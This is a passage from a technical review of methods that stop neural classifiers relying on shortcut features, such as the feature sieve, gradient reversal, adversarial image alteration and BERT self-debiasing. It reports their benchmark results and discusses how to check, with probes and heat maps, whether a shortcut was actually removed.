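The patch classifier $h$ is trained to reduce its own loss, while the lower layers are trained to increase that loss and still help the whole network classify the image. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much increasing the patch classifier's loss counts in training the lower layers. In the basic version, $h$ is a single linear layer with the same weights at every position, so it adds little computation.

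The penalty begins only after the network has been trained to convergence in the standard way or initialized with pretrained weights. Wang and colleagues say this order matters, especially for modern architectures.

The earlier analysis of the sieve found that the upper layers must be able to extract something that the auxiliary classifier can't. PAR meets this condition by design, because the patch classifier classifies each position separately, while the upper layers combine information across positions. This restriction on the patch classifier also causes PAR to miss some simple shortcuts. A classifier that treats all positions alike would mostly miss a white patch whose position reveals the class, as in the example from Murali and colleagues.

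Wang and colleagues tested PAR on images whose colours or textures differ from those in training. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 63.9% accuracy on four altered versions of the test set, and PAR raised this to 66.3%. Moving the penalty from the first layer to the second gave 62.9%, worse than no penalty. But the second layer was the better choice on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When sketches were the unseen style, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 62.6% with the penalty on the first layer and to 64.1% with it on the second.

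For a larger test, they built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, collected through image searches. They took AlexNet, an early convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it with PAR for five more epochs on the original photographs. The table gives the percentage of sketches for which the first guess was correct, and the percentage for which the correct class was among the first five guesses. HEX is an earlier method for removing superficial statistics such as texture, and JiGen trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles as well as to classify images.

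| | First guess | First five |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.0 | 24.8 |
| HEX | 12.9 | 26.5 |
| PAR | 13.1 | 26.3 |
| JiGen, extra data augmentation | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| PAR, extra data augmentation | 14.9 | 29.5 |

PAR is one percentage point more accurate than AlexNet and about level with HEX. Its gain over AlexNet is the net result of 1,617 sketches that only PAR got right and 1,098 that only AlexNet got right. Some of the gains look like what the method is meant to produce. PAR correctly classified an Afghan hound that AlexNet took for a mop, probably because of the fur, and a stethoscope that AlexNet took for a hook. Some of the losses make sense too, such as keyboards with missing keys that PAR classified as crossword puzzles. PAR still recognises only 13% of sketches, so it has not learned to classify by overall shape.

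### Gradient reversal and the uniform target

PAR trains its lower layers by gradient reversal, which Ganin and colleagues popularised in 2016. In their method, the extra classifier predicts which dataset an image comes from, and the lower layers learn features that make this prediction harder, so that a classifier trained on one dataset also works on another. In PAR, the extra classifier predicts the label instead.

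Gradient reversal changes ordinary training only by flipping the sign of the extra classifier's gradient before it reaches the lower layers. The classifier itself updates as usual, so each update makes it better at its task and makes the lower layers less useful to it. The feature sieve also trains the classifier and the lower layers against each other, but in separate steps, and Tiwari and Shenoy push the classifier's output towards equal probabilities for all classes instead of away from the correct label.

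The choice of target affects the size of the gradient. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the extra classifier gives to the correct one. The gradient that lowers that class's logit is $1-p$ with reversal and $p-\tfrac12$ with the uniform target.

| Probability of the correct class | Reversal | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
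| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

When the extra classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1), the uniform target gives a gradient four times as large as reversal does, and at (0.99, 0.01) about fifty times as large. The gradient under reversal scales with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct class, and this same factor causes gradient starvation in the main network. Reversal is therefore weakest against the features that let the extra classifier predict most confidently, which are likely to include an obvious background.

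Reversal pushes harder when the extra classifier is unsure. With $n$ classes, the two forces are equal at $p = \tfrac12(1+\tfrac1n)$, which is almost exactly 0.5 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier that sees one small patch will rarely give the right class that high a probability, so reversal probably suits PAR better than it would suit the sieve's deeper auxiliary classifiers.

Reversal also works better when class sizes are unequal. In the earlier Waterbirds example, where the extra classifier assigns every image a 77% probability of being a landbird, reversal pushes the landbird logit down by 0.23 on each landbird and up by 0.77 on each waterbird. These pushes cancel on average because 77% of the images are landbirds, whereas the uniform target keeps pushing the logit down.

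The drawback of reversal is that it rewards mistakes. When the classifier is already wrong, as in the first row of the table, reversal pushes it to be more wrong, while the uniform target pulls its output back towards even odds.

In the workshop paper *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025) propose a modified feature sieve, a penalty based on correlations between neurons, and a technique they call self-supervised augmentation. They tested all three on a custom dataset, so their results don't show how the modified sieve compares with the original on the usual benchmarks.

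### Altering the images

One can also remove a shortcut before the image reaches the classifier. Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge*, use three networks to do this:

1. Train a classifier $B$ in the standard way and freeze it. It presumably relies on the shortcut.
2. Train an autoencoder $A$, a network that takes an image and produces an image, to change each picture slightly so that $B$ gives every class the same probability.
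3. Train a new classifier $E$ to predict the correct label from the changed pictures.

The second and third steps alternate. With $u$ as the uniform distribution and MSE as the mean squared error, the losses are

$$L_A = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(B(A(x)),u\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(A(x),x\big), \qquad L_E = \mathrm{MSE}\big(E(A(x)),y\big).$$

The second term of $L_A$ keeps the picture close to the original, because otherwise the autoencoder could confuse $B$ by erasing everything.

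This is the same target as in the feature sieve, and Niu and colleagues chose it for a similar reason. They want $B$ to be completely confused, whereas an adversarial example only has to make a classifier answer wrongly. But with squared error, the push toward this target fades as $B$ grows confident, much as it does with reversal. If $B$ outputs softmax probabilities for two classes, the push on the correct logit is $2(p-\tfrac12)\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.072 at $p=0.9$ and 0.010 at $p=0.99$. A fully trained classifier is confident about most images.

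They also tried the more obvious approach of training two networks while pushing their internal features apart. The networks rarely learned anything but the shortcut, which the researchers attribute to the many ways a network can represent the same function.

On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, the method raised test accuracy from 52.1% to 82.0% when 1% of the training images conflicted with the colour, and from 82.2% to 88.7% when 5% did. An earlier method that also uses no knowledge of the shortcut scored 81.7% and 89.7%, so the two performed similarly on this dataset. The advantage was larger on BAR, where standard training reached 49.9%, the earlier method 63.5% and Niu and colleagues' method 69.5%. Tiwari and Shenoy's own baseline on BAR was only 35.3%, so the gains in the two papers aren't directly comparable. On CelebA, Niu and colleagues predicted heavy make-up, with gender as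 the shortcut, and accuracy on conflicting images rose from 33.8% to 64.1%.

Working on images has the advantage that people can look at the result. On Colored MNIST, the autoencoder recolored the digits without changing their shapes. On CelebA, it blurred the outline of the face, and on BAR, it mostly added noise to the surroundings.

That noise may not remove the shortcut. Small changes to an image easily confuse neural networks, and $B$ is frozen, so the autoencoder could learn a pattern that confuses $B$ in particular but leaves the rocks behind the climber recognisable. The new classifier could then learn to rely on the rocks too. The sieve avoids the equivalent problem by retraining its auxiliary classifier after every forgetting step. Niu and colleagues suggest adding $E$ to the set of frozen classifiers and repeating the procedure, though they usually stop at two models. The BAR results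 indicate that the noise does remove some information the shortcut depends on, and heat maps show $E$ responding to the climber where the first classifier responded to the mountain.

How to use the two classifiers afterwards depends on the task. Niu and colleagues suggest combining their features rather than discarding either one by default. To avoid a known kind of bias, they propose keeping the classifier that does better on the training data, reasoning that the shortcut matches the label less often than the core feature does. This rule needs training examples in which the shortcut conflicts with the label, because without them the biased classifier can score just as well.

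Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, had already used a similar image-altering network, which they call a lens, for a different purpose. In self-supervised learning, a network first trains on a task whose labels can be generated automatically, such as predicting how far a photograph has been rotated. This is meant to make the network learn to recognise objects. But a watermark also shows which way is up, and a network that relies on watermarks learns little about objects.

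The lens trains at the same time as the main network, with the loss

$$L_{\text{lens}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - \mathrm{lens}(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

For $L_{\text{adv}}$ they use either the negative of the task loss, which is equivalent to gradient reversal, or the cross-entropy with the class to which the network currently assigns the lowest probability. The gradient of the second option stays large when the network is confident. For example, at an output of (0.9, 0.1), its gradient with respect to the first logit has magnitude 0.9. The main network keeps learning from the altered images, so it can also expose a shortcut that the lens has only disguised.

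In their controlled test, they added an artificial cue to CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a network to detect rotation, and then fitted a linear classifier on its frozen features to recognise the objects. Accuracy was 81.8% on clean photographs. A small arrow in one corner cut it to 17.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and the lens brought it back to 76.8%. With coloured fringes, which imitate a common camera defect, accuracy was 19.3% without the lens and 73.5% with it. In larger tests of four such tasks on ImageNet and video frames, the lens improved the features every time.

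People who train a self-supervised network usually don't know what it will be used for, and an easy feature such as the watermark might be what matters for a later task. Minderer and colleagues therefore train on both the original and the altered images and combine the two sets of features at the end. The sieve has no similar step, but there is less need for one because its task is known.

The penalty on changed pixels also affects which shortcuts these methods can remove. A watermark covers few pixels and a colour fringe alters many pixels slightly, so removing either incurs a small penalty. A forest behind a bird fills most of the picture, so painting it out incurs a much larger penalty, however easy the forest is to learn. The methods should therefore work best on small or faint cues. As its title suggests, *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) targets localized shortcuts. It adapts the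 adversarial autoencoder to supervised classification and, unlike earlier supervised versions, uses the altered images to train a more robust classifier.

### Penalising agreement with a simple model

A separate, deliberately simple model can take the place of an early layer. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, first train such a model $M_s$ on the task. They then train the full network $M$ with a penalty on how much its predictions have in common with those of $M_s$:

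$$\min_M\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_M(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\hat I(M;M_s\mid Y).$$

The penalty estimates conditional mutual information, the information that one model's prediction gives about the other's once the label is known. Conditioning on the label is necessary because two accurate models will agree most of the time, whichever features they rely on.

Suppose the simple model classifies by background alone, which gives the right answer for 95% of waterbirds. If the full network does the same, the two models agree on every waterbird, including the mistakes, and their answers share 0.29 bits of information per image. If the full network recognises the birds perfectly, its answer is the same for all waterbirds and carries no information about the background, so the penalty is zero.

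The method would fail on data without conflicting examples if it used yes-or-no predictions. Both models would always be right, so the penalty would be zero even if the network used only the shortcut. Vasudeva and colleagues estimate the penalty from predicted probabilities, mainly so that they can compute gradients, but probabilities also vary between images that a model gets right. This may be why the trained network used both features on a version of the slab data from Shah and colleagues in which both features predict the label perfectly.

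For a simplified case they prove how far the penalty shifts a model towards the core features. The data have $d$ core features with noise $\sigma_1$ and one spurious feature with noise $\sigma_2$, and the model is linear. The spurious feature is clearer than any single core feature, so a simple model that may use only one feature picks it. If the conditional mutual information may not exceed $\tfrac12\log(1+c^2)$, and this limit is tight enough to matter, the weights satisfy

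$$\frac{|w_{\text{core}}|}{|w_{\text{spurious}}|} = \frac{\sigma_2}{c\sqrt d\,\sigma_1}.$$

In their illustration, with one core feature, $\sigma_1=1.5$, $\sigma_2=0.5$ and $c=0.01$, the core feature gets 33 times the weight of the spurious one. This result depends on the simple model relying on the spurious feature.

The practical difficulty is therefore choosing how simple the simple model should be. For Waterbirds they compared a linear model, a shallow convolutional network, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the shallow network worked best. A linear model can't recognise the background, and a ResNet also learns something about the bird, which the penalty then discourages. To check the shallow network, they trained it on backgrounds alone, where it reached 78.4%, and on cut-out birds alone, where it reached 60.4%. The attachment point and the auxiliary depth control the same trade-off in the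 feature sieve, but a model with no connection to the main network is easier to test beforehand.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%). JTT ("just train twice") trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Only Group DRO uses group labels in training.

| | Standard training | JTT | Vasudeva and colleagues | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
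| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 75.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 74.8 | 69.9 |

The method beats JTT only on CivilComments, where average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 84.2%. The method also uses validation data with group labels to select models.

Vasudeva and colleagues describe their result on CelebA as weak, although it is 28 points above standard training. They attribute this to gender not being much simpler than hair colour. On a balanced subset, a shallow network recognised gender with 88.3% accuracy and hair colour with 84.3%. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that networks encode gender late, and it suggests that a method that looks for simple features can't easily distinguish gender from hair colour on CelebA.

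### Opposing another network's gradients

Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, train two networks in parallel on the same batches. The "student" trains normally and picks up the shortcut. The "teacher", which is the one they keep, learns to respond to the input differently from the student. (They reverse the usual names on purpose.)

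The comparison uses saliency maps, which record how much the output would change if one changed each part of the input. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the student's and the teacher's outputs with respect to the input, and let $N$ divide a map by its largest absolute value. The teacher minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert N(-g_s) - N(g_t)\rVert^2 .$$

Mitchell and colleagues intend the second term to make the teacher assign low importance wherever the student assigns high importance, but the formula as written does something else. For example, the student's map might be 1 for the background and 0.2 for the bird.

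| What the teacher responds to | Map | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the student | (1, 0.2) | 4.16 |
| The bird only | (0, 1) | 2.44 |
| The bird, and the background in reverse | (−1, 1) | 1.44 |
| Both in reverse | (−1, −0.2) | 0 |

The penalty is lower for a teacher that treats water as evidence against a waterbird than for one that ignores water. Gradient reversal has the same weakness, because a model that uses a feature in reverse still relies on it. The classification loss counteracts this, since water does occur with waterbirds in the training data, and a suitable $\lambda$ can leave the background with almost no influence. Finding that value depends on validation data. Mitchell and colleagues chose $\lambda$, the learning rate and the regularisation by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, although they state that their method needs none.

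With that tuning, ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. The reported baseline for Waterbirds is 60.0% with standard training, but Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from standard training tuned on the same kind of data, so most of the apparent gain may come from tuning. On UrbanCars, where the background and a second object in the picture are both shortcuts, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 28.4% to 71.6%.

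In these experiments they froze everything except the final linear layer and took the gradients with respect to that layer's input, which are the layer's weights. So the method they tested selects from features that pretraining already provided, and doesn't train early layers to find others. When they trained all the layers of a ResNet-50 from random weights on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 50.7%, which is well above the 23.5% of standard training but about the same as guessing.

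In a small proof of concept where the method had to shape the features itself, it raised accuracy on ordinary digits from 85% to 95% when the shortcut was a label encoded in the upper-left corner. When the shortcut was the digit's colour, accuracy reached only 40%, compared with 21% for standard training. A saliency map can separate a corner from a digit, but it is much less useful when the shortcut and the core feature occupy the same pixels.

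### Shallow layers in language models

Text classifiers also use shortcuts, such as negation in MultiNLI or the number of shared words in paraphrase detection. Earlier research found that the lower layers of the language model BERT mainly encode vocabulary and syntax, which contain such cues. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues therefore attach a small classifier, the bias model, to the third of BERT's twelve layers.

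The bias model computes an attention weight $a_i$ for each token (a word or part of one). The weights add up to 1, and the bias model predicts the label from the weighted average of the token activations $h_i$. As with the sieve's auxiliary classifier, its loss changes only its own parameters, so training it does not reinforce the BERT features it uses. Training then uses the bias model in two ways.

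The first is to add random noise $z_i$ to the activations that the upper layers receive:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + a_i z_i .$$

If the bias model bases its answer mostly on "not", that token gets most of the noise. Examples that are easy for the bias model also get less weight. When the bias model gives the correct label a probability $p_b$ above 0.8, the example's weight in the main loss is $1-p_b$, so an example at 0.95 has a twentieth of the usual weight. When BERT gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, that probability becomes the example's weight in the bias model's loss, which keeps the bias model focused on easy cases early in training.

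Ghaddar and colleagues trained models on three tasks and tested them on existing datasets designed so that the usual shortcuts fail: HANS for inference between sentences, FEVER Symmetric for fact checking and PAWS for paraphrase detection. The table shows accuracy (%) with parts of the method removed.

| | HANS | FEVER Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4 | 55.1 | 33.5 |
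| Full method | 71.2 | 63.8 | 46.5 |
| Without noise | 68.6 | 61.6 | 42.4 |
| Without reweighting BERT's examples | 62.8 | 57.4 | 36.7 |
| Without reweighting the bias model's examples | 64.6 | 60.3 | 39.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by less than 1.5 points on each task. Most of the gain comes from reweighting. Noise alone adds 0.4 points on HANS and two or three on the other sets, though adding it to reweighting gains a further two to four. Of the two parts, the noise is more similar to the feature sieve, and the reweighting resembles DEDIER. In this experiment, an early classifier was therefore more useful for identifying examples that are too easy than for deciding which features to suppress. A learned forgetting step might suppress features better than random noise, which the upper layers can partly average out over many updates.

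The last row of the table is also relevant to the sieve. Without reweighting, the bias model's training accuracy on fact checking rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the main model did worse on both kinds of test data. A bias model that becomes too accurate starts to solve examples that need more than a shortcut, and training then gives those examples less weight. Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training a purely biased model is as hard and as important as training the robust one.

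They tuned the settings on the same challenge sets they report results on, as earlier work had done, and acknowledge that this isn't ideal. To limit the effect, they used one set of values for all three tasks. They also found that attaching the bias model to the fourth layer worked about as well as attaching it to the third. A later study, *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (2023), also attaches classifiers to individual layers, and compares how quickly they fit examples that follow a bias and examples that go against it.

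## Checking that the right feature was removed

A low forgetting loss at the end of training may mean that the lower layers no longer encode information about the water, that they no longer encode information about the bird, or that they still encode the water in a form the auxiliary classifier can't detect. Distinguishing these cases requires new measurements of what the trained network's layers encode and what its predictions depend on.

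### What success looked like in the sieve's own probes

Tiwari and Shenoy checked their networks by applying linear probes to the layers of a ResNet-50 repeatedly as it trained on CIFAR-MNIST. As described earlier, the sieve made the digit (the shortcut) harder to decode from the early layers and the photograph (the core feature) easier to decode from the later ones. Successful removal should produce this pattern, since the erasure acts on the early layers.

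But better decodability came with only slightly better predictions. In the controllability experiment on the same dataset, the sieve's accuracy from the photograph was about four points higher than that of standard training. A probe is trained separately on labels for the photograph. The network's last layer is trained on images whose label can also be predicted from the digit, so it may put little weight on a photograph feature that a probe can easily decode.

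On CelebA, gender was easier to decode than hair colour after standard training. With the sieve, hair colour was easier to decode, and gender decodability dropped most in the upper layers. The reversal is weak evidence that the sieve suppressed gender, because Tiwari and Shenoy don't mention balancing the classes for their probes. Only about 15% of CelebA's training images show blond hair, so a probe that always answers "not blond" is right about 85% of the time. The numbers of men and women are much closer, so always answering with the more common gender gives a lower score. Gender could therefore score below hair colour and still be quite decodable. The drop in gender's own score, compared with standard training at the same layer, is better evidence.

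That comparison has to be made layer by layer. *Debiasify* (2024) reports that gender generally became harder for probes to decode in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way to recognise attributes such as blond hair, so a low gender score near the output can occur without any erasure. The same result qualifies the earlier description of gender as a late cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the damage from gender arises mostly in late layers, but the information seems to be available much earlier, where an auxiliary classifier could find it.

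### What heat maps can show

Tiwari and Shenoy also present heat maps for six photographs, three from BAR and three from NICO. The standard network responds strongly to the background in these images, and the sieved network responds to the person or animal. They made the maps with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions raise the score $s_c$ of a class $c$. A convolutional layer produces a set of activation grids $A_k$, and Grad-CAM adds them up with weights that depend on the gradient:

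$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \text{average over positions of } \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k}.$$

The map can reveal a gross error, such as a classifier of climbing photographs responding only to the rock face, but it can't show which property of a region the network uses. On Colored MNIST, a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a network that used either one could produce the same map.

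The maps are also coarse. For a standard ResNet-18 input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional stage outputs a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Each cell's value depends on an area much larger than its block, so heat on a bird may partly reflect the water around it. The formula also discards negative values, so the map for "waterbird" omits regions that count against that class.

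Six images can't establish how often the network's focus improved, and Tiwari and Shenoy give no counts. One could get a count by adapting a measure from Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in every Waterbirds training image. For each unit of a pretrained network, they then compared how strongly the unit responded to bird pixels and to background pixels. Applied to a heat map $H$ and a bird outline $m$, which is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, the measure is

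$$d = \frac{\sum m H}{\sum m} - \frac{\sum (1-m) H}{\sum (1-m)}.$$

A positive $d$ means that the average bird pixel has more heat than the average background pixel. Averaging $d$ over the whole test set, for both the sieved network and a network with standard training, would be much more informative than selected examples, but it would still measure only where the heat is.

### Which measurements to take

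The natural comparison is with a network trained with the same settings but a forgetting weight of zero, using the same probes on the same layers of both networks. A probe's score needn't fall to chance after erasure, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour even from untrained networks.

Any probe needs data without the spurious correlation. On the Waterbirds training set, a probe for the background could score 95% using only information about the bird, even if training had completely removed the background from the layer being probed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out this effect in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* and add that a score of 95% doesn't prove that the background is gone either.

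Probes need to be paired with a test of whether the network uses the feature, such as the scrambling test from Shah and colleagues. For photographs, this means pasting the bird onto other backgrounds and counting how many predictions change. A probe may still be able to decode a shortcut that doesn't affect the predictions much. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks do not forget spurious features even after they have fully learned the core ones, and that the two kinds of feature form separate subnetworks. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that retraining the final layer changes how much a feature contributes to the output but not how well it can be decoded. So if a probe can still decode the shortcut, the sieve has not erased it, but the classifier may still be good.

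The table gives the pattern to expect for a success and for four kinds of failure. All comparisons are with the network trained without forgetting.

| | Probe for the shortcut | Probe for the core feature | Accuracy on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Lower with every size of probe | Higher in the upper layers | Higher |
| Shortcut hidden | Lower with a small probe, unchanged with a large one | Little change | Little change |
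| Core feature erased too | Lower | Lower | Little change or lower |
| Useful features underused | Varies | Good in a middle layer | Better from a middle layer than from the output |
| Wrong feature erased | Lower for the feature that training targeted | Low for the feature that mattered | Lower on data from the intended use |

### The shortcut may be hidden

Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated the hidden shortcut with text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An extra classifier, the adversary, predicted the writer's race, gender or age from the network's internal representation, and gradient reversal trained the representation to make those predictions fail. Each attribute had two equally common values in the data, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

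Elazar and Goldberg found that a representation can still reveal an attribute after the adversary's accuracy has fallen to around 50%, the level of chance, and stayed there. They froze the representation and trained a fresh classifier on it, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. In the sentiment task, the fresh classifier predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the adversary. On 10,000 balanced test tweets, chance alone would rarely move a score by more than one point. The next table shows how accurately (%) fresh classifiers recovered each attribute.

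| Main task and attribute | Without an adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The fresh classifier recovered race with even higher accuracy, 59.7%, on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from the tweets the adversary had trained on, so overfitting doesn't explain the leak.

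The sieve's design partly addresses this, since its auxiliary classifier retrains between forgetting steps and can find a shortcut that has moved. But Elazar and Goldberg's adversary also kept training throughout, and this didn't prevent the leak. Resetting the adversary's weights every few epochs didn't help, nor did letting it train for a while before it affected the representation. They used gradient reversal, so the leak with a uniform target may be larger or smaller.

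A similar problem affects methods that remove parts of a finished representation. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests a method that replaces 100 of the 512 dimensions in an image embedding, choosing those most informative about a person's race, gender or age. Linear probes on the altered embeddings lost less than 1% of their accuracy, probably because the other 412 dimensions contain much of the same information.

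Elazar and Goldberg's test needs one change to check the sieve for a hidden shortcut. Their adversary and their fresh classifier both predict the attribute that should be removed, whereas the sieve's auxiliary classifier predicts the class label. The network needs information about the label to work, so a fresh classifier that recovers it doesn't indicate failure. The fresh classifier should instead predict the shortcut itself, for example water or land, on images where the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

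At least three sizes of probe are useful: a linear one, one the size of the auxiliary classifier, and one as large as the network's upper layers. If the linear probe fails but the largest succeeds, the upper layers could still use the shortcut. The data-processing inequality implies that no later layer can use information that is absent from the layer below, but a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Large probes also need enough data, or they may fail because they overfit.

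If the shortcut was only hidden, a larger auxiliary classifier or a longer interval between forgetting steps may expose it. Elazar and Goldberg found that larger adversaries helped for gender and age, but not for race in the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8% and lowered sentiment accuracy by about one point. With ten, the model could no longer learn the main task. No setting worked best everywhere, and none stopped the leakage entirely. Nobody seems to have tried several auxiliary classifiers in the sieve.

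### The core feature may be erased too

Kumar and colleagues show why a probe is an unreliable guide to what should be removed. They study methods that train a probe to detect an unwanted concept and then remove whatever the probe uses. They prove that even when the concept's own features suffice for perfect accuracy, the probe can also use the core features if those features match the concept on the examples closest to the decision boundary.

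For example, suppose a layer represents each image with two numbers, $b$ and $g$, where $b$ is positive for waterbirds and $g$ is positive for water. A waterbird beside a faint pond has $(b,g)=(1,1)$, and a landbird in front of open sea has $(-1,3)$. Two images on land have the opposite values, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$. A probe for water that uses $g$ alone classifies all four images correctly, with a smallest margin of 1. A probe that uses $(b+g)/\sqrt2$ also classifies them all correctly, with a margin of 1.41 on each. Training that maximises the smallest margin therefore produces the mixed probe, and training with logistic loss tends towards the same solution.

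Null-space projection, one of the two kinds of method that Kumar and colleagues examine, then deletes the direction that the probe uses. In the example, this replaces $b$ with $(b-g)/2$, so a classifier that had correctly used only the bird now also depends on the background. For a landbird in dense forest, at $(-1,-3)$, the bird value changes from −1 to +1, and the classifier now calls it a waterbird.

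The experiments used three real text datasets and a synthetic one. They started with "clean" classifiers, trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept did not help predict the label. A good removal method should not change such a classifier. Repeated projection reduced accuracy to 50% on the synthetic data. On MultiNLI, where the concept was negation, accuracy also fell to 50% whenever negation correlated with the label, and on two Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. In the synthetic data, the useful features disappeared faster when the correlation was stronger.

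Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In one synthetic case, where the concept matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the seventh removal step. By then, changing the concept in a sentence shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

The other kind of method, adversarial removal, is closer to the sieve because it trains the representation and the probe together. On MultiNLI, it reduced the classifier's dependence on negation but left a substantial amount, and it produced no significant reduction on the other datasets. It also caused a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a linear case, a representation that keeps the concept can give the probe the same accuracy as one without it, while giving the main classifier a larger margin.

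They conjecture that every removal method based on probes has similar problems. The sieve is in one respect more vulnerable than the methods they tested, because its auxiliary classifier learns from the class labels, which the core feature also predicts, while their probes learn from labels for the unwanted concept. The sieve's training favours the shortcut only to the extent that the shortcut is easier to extract.

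The sieve has protections that null-space projection lacks. In their main projection experiments, Kumar and colleagues kept the final classifier frozen, so it couldn't adapt to the altered representation. In the sieve, the main loss keeps training the whole network between forgetting steps and can restore a core feature that the last step weakened. Limiting the auxiliary classifier's size and training time also helps, as does choosing the settings by validation error. These protections make total collapse unlikely, but partial damage is still possible.

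To measure that damage, one can run the sieve with its tuned settings on data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Erasure has nothing useful to remove there, so any loss of accuracy relative to standard training is a cost of the method. This adapts the clean-classifier check of Kumar and colleagues, who also propose a score for the finished classifier $f$:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on conflicting examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples}}\,\right|.$$

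For Waterbirds, the clean classifier could train on the 1,241 images with water backgrounds. If it got 90% of the conflicting test images right and the sieve got 81%, the score would be 0.10, where zero is a perfect match. But a clean classifier trained on so few images may be weak, which would make the sieve look better than it is. Because the score uses an absolute value, a sieve that got 99% would also score 0.10, so both accuracies should appear beside the score.

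When the probes show that the core feature has weakened, the first things to try are a smaller auxiliary classifier, an earlier attachment point and a lower forgetting weight. These help only if the core and spurious features are separable at some layer. Darbinyan and colleagues found that the two often aren't separable, at least at the end of a pretrained network. Linear classifiers trained on a pretrained ResNet-50's features for Waterbirds reached 60.2% worst-group accuracy. Keeping only the 100 units that responded most to the bird rather than the background raised this to 67.7%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 82.9%, so removing units closed only a third of the gap, even though the researchers used an outline of every bird to choose which units to keep.

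Learning a linear transformation that separates the bird from the background closed most of the remaining gap, bringing worst-group accuracy to 78.7%. An additional feature-selection step raised it to 81.7%. This approach requires background labels for the training images, and bird and background features are harder to separate with less information. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that finds and suppresses spurious directions in a frozen network without background labels. It improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to 17.9 points, but according to the paper, when several directions share the bias, suppressing them can also suppress features needed for the task.

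### The useful features may be in earlier layers

The feature sieve is designed to remove features from early layers and learn better ones in later layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found that middle layers often hold features that generalise better than those just before the output. They froze publicly available trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer.

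In one set of experiments, new classifiers were trained on features from individual layers, using the same skewed data as the network. On Waterbirds, the classifier on the last layer reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy, and the best one on an earlier layer reached 87.1%. The gap was larger on CelebA (56.0% and 82.0%) and on MultiCelebA, a variant with several shortcuts (20.8% and 46.0%).

The final features still contained the information needed to identify the bird, but a classifier trained on skewed data made poor use of it. When Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on shifted data instead, the last two layers of features did almost equally well on Waterbirds, at 93.9% and 94.0%. On MultiCelebA, some of the needed information does seem to have been lost, since an earlier layer stayed 6.3 points ahead even with plenty of shifted data.

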